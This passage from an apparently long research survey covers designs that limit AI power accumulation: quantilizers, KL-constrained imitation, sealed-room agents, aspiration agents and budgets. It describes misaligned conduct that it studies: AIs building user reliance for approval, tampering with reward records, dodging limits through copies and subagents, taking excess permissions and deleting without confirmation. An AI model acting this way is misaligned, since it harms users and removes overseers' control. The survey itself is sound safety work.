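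These figures depend partly on the baseline, which is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant doesn't move it. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. In other layouts the assistant does real damage, for example by standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

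Yang and colleagues then tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. This objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is hard in a busy place. A rule that people must keep 60 units has to specify which people, because if it protects only the total, an assistant can satisfy it by taking from a bystander and giving to its user.

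### An adviser that can only talk

People can also lose power without losing any option. A driver starts asking an AI for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later the driver follows it turn by turn and couldn't plan the route alone. Oberman models this by tracking reliance, *ε*, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. Each round,

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

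where *η* is how much the latest message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The person's power is what they can guarantee whatever the AI says. In the simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always do the hard task. If the AI recommends the easy one, they do it a fraction *ε* of the time, so they can guarantee only 1 − *ε*.

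The AI earns approval from the user, and users who rely on it more approve of it more. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 now. It also raises *ε* from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. If the AI discounts each round by 5%, the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session add about 0.097 in total, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session, the gain is about 0.102, so building reliance becomes the better strategy. If the relationship has no end and reliance doesn't fade, the AI keeps building reliance until *ε* reaches about 0.47, and an AI that discounts later rounds less raises it further.

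The person and the AI divide a fixed total of this kind of influence. The person can guarantee 1 − *ε* and the AI directs *ε*, so a rule that the person must keep at least 0.6 limits the AI to 0.4. A fixed cap on reliance would therefore protect the person's share and limit the AI's. Checking *ε* only when the AI is first deployed would not do this, because the conversation then changes *ε*. Wiping the AI's memory and the person's accumulated reliance often enough removes the incentive to build that reliance. Neither a cap nor a reset undoes what the AI has already steered the person into, or restores skills lost through disuse.

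The model is deliberately simple. Oberman leaves out independent uses of advice. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The 15-round threshold follows from the chosen numbers and isn't an estimate of how long a real conversation can safely last.

### Options at somebody else's pleasure

An AI that could close people's options whenever it chose may leave them less free than before, even if it keeps every option open and no one comes to rely on its advice. This objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known living defender is Philip Pettit. The tradition defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of their interests. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, recalls the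 Roman view that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If such an AI is kind, people may be able to do whatever they like, but only as long as it stays kind. As Sparrow puts it, "The pets of kind owners are still pets." Even a guarantee from designers that the AI will never want to harm anyone is not enough, because it would still be able to. Sparrow concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

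This is an argument against relying on any lower limit on people's options, and a reason the 940 units matter even if the AI never uses them against anyone. Suppose a person has 100 sure options and a robot could close 99 of them but never will. Under Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure, which depends on what will probably happen, the person has log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, provided they carry on as before. A worst-case count gives one option, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure is closer to Pettit's idea, because in it people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. An unused threat can therefore lower people's power, which gives the robot a reason to make binding promises. Oberman, citing Pettit, defines a person's power as what they can secure against the worst advice.

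*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already infringes this kind of liberty by subjecting users to arbitrary power. Thomas Simpson objects to the ideal itself, arguing that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual, so nobody can be free in this sense.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply to Simpson, and part of their account also suggests an answer to Sparrow. On their account, a person is unfree when another party has an *uncontrolled* ability to interfere with them. A democratic state is far stronger than any citizen, but elections, courts and the prospect of popular resistance constrain it. These protections have to work whatever the stronger party wants, so its good intentions don't count. They don't have to be perfect, but they should be strong enough, roughly, that people can look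 each other in the eye without fear or deference.

By this standard, an AI could hold a great deal of power without dominating anyone, if people could reliably contest its decisions and take that power away. The 940 units might be acceptable if they were in data centres that courts could order closed, with staff who would obey the order. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence could defeat any such arrangement. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

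The comparison with the state is also weaker because a government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can all refuse to cooperate, whereas an AI that runs its own factories may need very few people. The institutional reply therefore works only while the AI remains weak enough, or dependent enough on people, for institutions to control it. This amounts to an upper limit on the AI's power, set by the strength of the institutions rather than by a fixed number of units. Those institutions can also weaken over time. As Oberman points out, the people who would enforce a cap on an AI's influence may be among its users.

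## Which designs do limit accumulation, and what do they give up?

A design can limit an agent's power without measuring it. An agent will usually gather little power if it rarely does anything that people wouldn't do, or if power in the outside world can't raise its reward. Designs based on these ideas don't need an estimate of attainable value, which subagents and incomplete searches distort. But these designs all depend on other assumptions and make the agent less useful.

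### Choosing from the top 1%

A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor developed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer supplies a base policy that gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and draws one of them.

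An action inside that fraction has its probability divided by *q*, and an action outside it is never chosen. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of leading to some outcome *E*, and adding these up, gives

chance of *E* under the quantilizer ≤ (chance of *E* under the base policy) / *q*

This holds even if the designer never thought of *E*. Suppose *q* is 0.01 and a person has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster each time they make a choice. The quantilizer's chance is then at most one in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single choice, but over 10,000 independent choices at that maximum risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The person's chance over the same number of choices is about 1%.

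The bound applies to smashing a vase as much as to seizing a data centre, so a quantilizer treats damage and accumulation alike. It also applies to building subagents, because that is an action with its own base probability. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base policy. This protection weakens if the people the quantilizer imitates set up automated assistants every day.

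A quantilizer can still accumulate resources in small, ordinary steps. Suppose a person rents an extra server on one day in a hundred, and the agent's utility rises with every server. Renting then makes up the top 1% of each day's choices, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 rents a server every day.

| Who chooses | Extra servers after 100 days |
|---|---|
| The person | 1 on average |
| A quantilizer choosing one day at a time | 100 |
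| A quantilizer choosing a whole 100-day plan | about 4.4 on average |

The person has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of renting on all 100 days. If the agent chooses daily, it can multiply the chance of renting by 100 each day, making this pattern certain. If it chooses the whole plan at once, it can multiply the pattern's chance by 100 only once. This limits accumulation much better, but the agent has to compare entire plans, and it does only about as well as the person would in their best 1% of attempts. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

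Quantilizers let common kinds of damage through in the same way. If a person knocks over a vase on one trip in a hundred to save time, and the utility function counts only time, the quantilizer may knock one over on every trip. *When to use quantilization* suggests this might matter less than it seems, because a teacher writing a reward may forget some possible failures but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

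### When the agent has to learn what people do

Nobody can write down how likely a person is to take every possible action, so in practice the base policy is usually a model trained on human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this can weaken the limit badly. They study a rule that developers often use when training language models with rewards. It limits the KL divergence between the agent's policy *π* and the base policy *β*:

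KL(*π* ‖ *β*) = the expected value of ln(*π*(*a*)/*β*(*a*)), when *π* chooses the actions

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and a budget of 10 nats corresponds to a *q* of about one in 22,000. But because KL divergence is an average, an agent with a 10-nat budget can make a rare event much more likely than a quantilizer with the same divergence can. The quantilizer could raise the probability of a one in a million event to 2.2% at most, while the agent could raise it to about 76%.

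Learning the model of human behavior from data adds another gap. The model may give a small probability to an action people would never take, because the training data can't rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but will sometimes take that action.

This problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. One such pattern is to behave like a person until something unprecedented happens, then pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The training data provides no evidence against this pattern, because the event isn't in the data. If the extra instructions take 30 bits to write, adopting the pattern adds about 30 bits of divergence, or 21 nats, however long the agent then runs. More training data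 hardly helps, because the agent needs only one simple event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extraordinarily slowly. So an agent could imitate a cautious person for years and then start buying everything it could on the first day of some new kind of market.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. The teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded to an automated judge, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. When the teacher could diverge from the base model by 20 nats over the conversation, it learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once both sides had fallen silent, the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell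 silent only some of the time, but GPT-3.5 still judged the original model's transcripts better in 85% of comparisons. The researchers doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would behave like this.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can use a small budget to switch to a simple habit and then keep the habit while using almost no more of the budget. The habit here was silence, so the result isn't evidence that agents would use the same gap to gather power. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody can build.

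The proposed repair comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model predicts that the person works with probability 0.9 and rents a server with probability 0.1, and another predicts that they always work, the imitator works with probability 0.9 and never rents. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks a person what to do. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the person is, so a KL budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the person.

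This restores the limit, but the agent may sometimes be unable to act without help, though the theory shows that requests for help become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to approximate the method well enough to test it, and they accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. The repaired agent may also do any damage that people ordinarily do.

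### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that removes the agent's reason to gather power. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode.

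Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to go out and buy it a data centre. By the time the operator has left the room, the episode is over and the agent's reward for it is fixed. A subagent in the outside world would also come too late to increase that reward, so the design doesn't need to define or count subagents.

But the agent has to learn how the world works, and it might learn something wrong. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds, which would give it a reason to trick the operator into changing that number after they leave. As long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory, this belief would fit the evidence as well as the truth does.

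To discourage such beliefs, the designers penalise memory use. Each of the agent's possible models of the world may use unlimited memory between episodes but only *ℓ* cells during one, and its prior weight is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is now a number between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more cells. A "benign" model is one in which the current episode's rewards don't depend on the outside effects of the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that as *β* approaches 0,

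the probability that the agent uses a benign model in every episode after some point → 1

The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. It also assumes that the room is sealed and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The memory assumption is the least certain. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at the better half of the agents on a public leaderboard and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This is some evidence that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but these agents were far simpler than any that could trick an operator.

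The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent becomes unambitious, so it doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour in early episodes. And the algorithm is impossible to run because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

Even a practical version would give up a great deal. The agent could answer questions, and Cohen and colleagues expect its answers could eventually be far better than a person's. But it couldn't run a business, repair a server or spend a week working online, because these all need the door open.

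The agent also has no reason to avoid causing damage outside. Suppose the operator asks for a way to kill mosquitoes and rewards a convincing recipe that also kills bees. The agent has nothing to gain from mentioning the bees. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may learn to be convincing instead of correct, but they don't consider this dangerous, since people can find the fault and try again with better-informed operators. That works for a faulty proof, but less well if people find the fault after somebody has sprayed the pesticide over a country.

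### Goals that an agent can finish

A ceiling on the task score, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, isn't enough to limit accumulation if the agent maximises its chance of reaching the ceiling. Suppose an agent's goal is to have ten paperclips. Once it has made them, it may be 99% sure that they will still exist next year, and it could raise that to 99.9% by guarding them. The paper on imitation by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues cites an earlier argument that an agent needs extensive control over threats to itself, including people, to make maximal long-term reward nearly certain.

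A limited reward can also leave the agent looking for an easier way to collect it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with three simulated needs in two small gridworld tasks. The agents were rewarded for reducing these needs, so the total reward for an episode equalled the need at the start minus the need at the end. An agent that began with a need of 5 could earn at most 5, and in principle it couldn't earn more by repeatedly creating a need and relieving it. Agents in both tasks still learned to tamper with the record of their needs that the reward function reads.

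Aspiration-based agents aim for a set of acceptable totals instead of maximising the goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) describes such an agent and gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find which expected totals it could still achieve after each action. It then chooses between actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total acceptable. If it has to make ten paperclips on average, and can choose between a cautious action that leads to eight and a bolder one that leads to 14, it takes the cautious one two-thirds of the time.

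The method guarantees that the agent meets any target that is achievable on average. The proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent already knows how it works, and that the agent can never return to an earlier state. Dima and colleagues suggest that learning could replace this prior knowledge, and early results with a single measure seem promising.

An agent told to make ten paperclips on average could meet that target with a 1% chance of making 1,000 and a 99% chance of making none, so the designer may also need to discourage variable results. The target also limits only the number of paperclips, so the agent could take over a factory and still make exactly ten. The designer could limit how many machines the agent holds, but would have to add a similar limit for every other resource that matters.

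Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom that the target leaves to apply other safety tests. One of them, which they call disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. For a state *s* it is

*H*(*s*) = ln of the sum, over actions *a*, of *e* raised to the power *H*(*s*, *a*)

where *H*(*s*, *a*) is the same quantity after the agent has taken action *a*. In a world without randomness this is the logarithm of the number of different courses of action still open. An agent with two choices at each of ten steps has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, and scores 6.9. Preferring actions with low scores discourages the agent from gathering options, which makes this an upper limit on ability.

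This test sets an upper limit but no lower one. Like a penalty on channel-capacity empowerment, it can favour an agent that destroys its own options, and it does not account for how much the possible outcomes differ. Dima and colleagues reduce these risks by using such tests only to make some actions more likely than others, and by suggesting a second test that favours staying close to a default policy.

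The project's introduction, *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, requires the decision procedure to be hard-coded, which rules out using a single trained network for everything, as most current language-model agents do. It also leaves open what to do about an agent that doesn't maximise anything itself but gets other agents to do so. This is Armstrong's subagent problem again, and the guarantee doesn't address it, since an agent can meet its target through a helper that gathers far more than the target requires.

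### Budgets, permissions and legal ceilings

A simpler way to stop an agent from renting 100 servers is for the rental company to refuse to rent it more than ten. This limit doesn't depend on what the agent wants or how it chooses, but it requires someone to control the supply and correctly count the servers the agent has rented.

An agent can get around a per-agent limit by copying itself. If each copy may have ten servers, an agent that starts 50 copies can have 500. The usual fix is to make an agent share its budget with any copies or other helpers it starts. If an agent with ten servers gives four to a helper, it keeps six, and the total stays at ten however many helpers there are. Nobody has to decide whether a helper counts as an agent, because the limit applies to the total number of servers.

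A shared budget works for rival goods such as servers, but not for a password, which an agent can give to 50 helpers and still have. Total resources can also grow when a helper earns its own money or persuades a person to rent servers for it. So the budget holds only if the supplier can trace these gains to the agent, which is harder when agents trade with one another.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues for restricting what agents may do, how much damage they could cause, and which secrets they can read. Luuk simulated agents that test ideas in search of new capabilities, some much better than others at picking good ideas. In a purely digital setting, a very capable agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the 100 steps needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because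 both agents had to wait for approval. For example, if the agents needed one day and 8.6 days without the waits, adding about 3.2 days to each agent's total would reduce the ratio to 2.8.

The simulated agents couldn't bypass the authorisation steps, and the result depends on that. The steps slowed accumulation but didn't cap it, since every agent eventually finished. A delay gives people time to notice what an agent is gathering, but someone still has to refuse permission. Luuk expects restrictions to work best where progress depends on slow physical experiments, and less well in purely digital settings, where many current agents work.

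*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes legal limits on how agentic a system may be. It divides agency into how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators would measure each of these from the model's internal activity, and developers could reduce them with "agency sliders", which shift that activity in a chosen direction. Some limits would depend on the agent's field of work, while others would be absolute, like a threshold for nuclear material.

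Boddy and Joseph haven't tested the sliders on agents and say the approach needs validation. Even if the sliders worked, they would measure an agent's dispositions rather than the resources it holds, so an agent with low persistence could still hold credentials for every system in a company. The ceiling applies to a system's level of agency, so a regulator would still have to decide how to treat 1,000 copies that each stay just below the ceiling. Copies that each give up easily might be quite persistent as a group if another takes over whenever one stops.

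None of these limits automatically prevents damage. An agent with a budget of one server can delete everything on it. Low persistence could cause harm if an agent deletes the old files and gives up before copying the new ones. Narrow permissions do better, because an agent with read-only access to a folder can't delete its contents or store more programs there. But many useful jobs require permission to change things. An agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete unwanted files, and that permission also lets it delete the only copy of the passwords.

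### Do agents gather too much more often than they destroy?

Researchers have tested agents for both kinds of failure, though seldom together. An early attempt was MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text adventure games. Scenes are labelled when the player gains power, harms others or breaks moral rules, such as by stealing or vandalising. The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving well, and reduced the bad behaviour by instructing or training agents differently.

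The benchmark reported scores relative to those of an agent that chose at random. These scores can show whether one agent seeks more power than another, but not whether agents seek power more often than they cause harm. If an agent scored 110 for power and 105 for harm, the difference could reflect how often the random agent did each. The games were also written by people, who often make gaining power part of the plot. The models that Pan and colleagues tested were several generations old by late 2026.

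More recent tests use realistic tools. Tests of tool choice, such as *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, found that agents often took more authority than they needed. On destructive actions, *Small agents should know what their tools do* found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times in the main test. It also cites ClawsBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents working with simulated email, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs, even with full supporting software. In another study it cites, frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

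These figures don't show which failure is more common. Some count runs and others count actions, and the repeated actions come from situations researchers designed to provoke them. A fair comparison would count the opportunities for each failure in the same set of tasks. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to delete something it shouldn't and does so ten times, and has 20 chances to take unneeded access and does so eight times. It makes more wrongful deletions, but the rate is 10% for deletion and 40% for access.

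Researchers may also be more likely to notice damage than unused access. They can find a missing file by comparing the folder before and after a run, but to find access that an agent has gained and hasn't used, they also need to compare its permissions.

The rules in *Small agents should know what their tools do* can miss some of an agent's gains. They sort tools into four kinds: those that only calculate, those that read, those that make correctable changes, and those that do something irreversible, such as deleting data, contacting people or spending money. An agent must ask for confirmation before using an irreversible tool, which includes paying for a server. But if an agent could give itself a new permission that somebody could later revoke, that would count as a correctable change, and the agent would only have to read its current permissions first. An agent that followed the rules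 perfectly could therefore collect one revocable permission after another without asking anyone. Training on these rules raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, though its caution carried over only partly to tools it hadn't seen.
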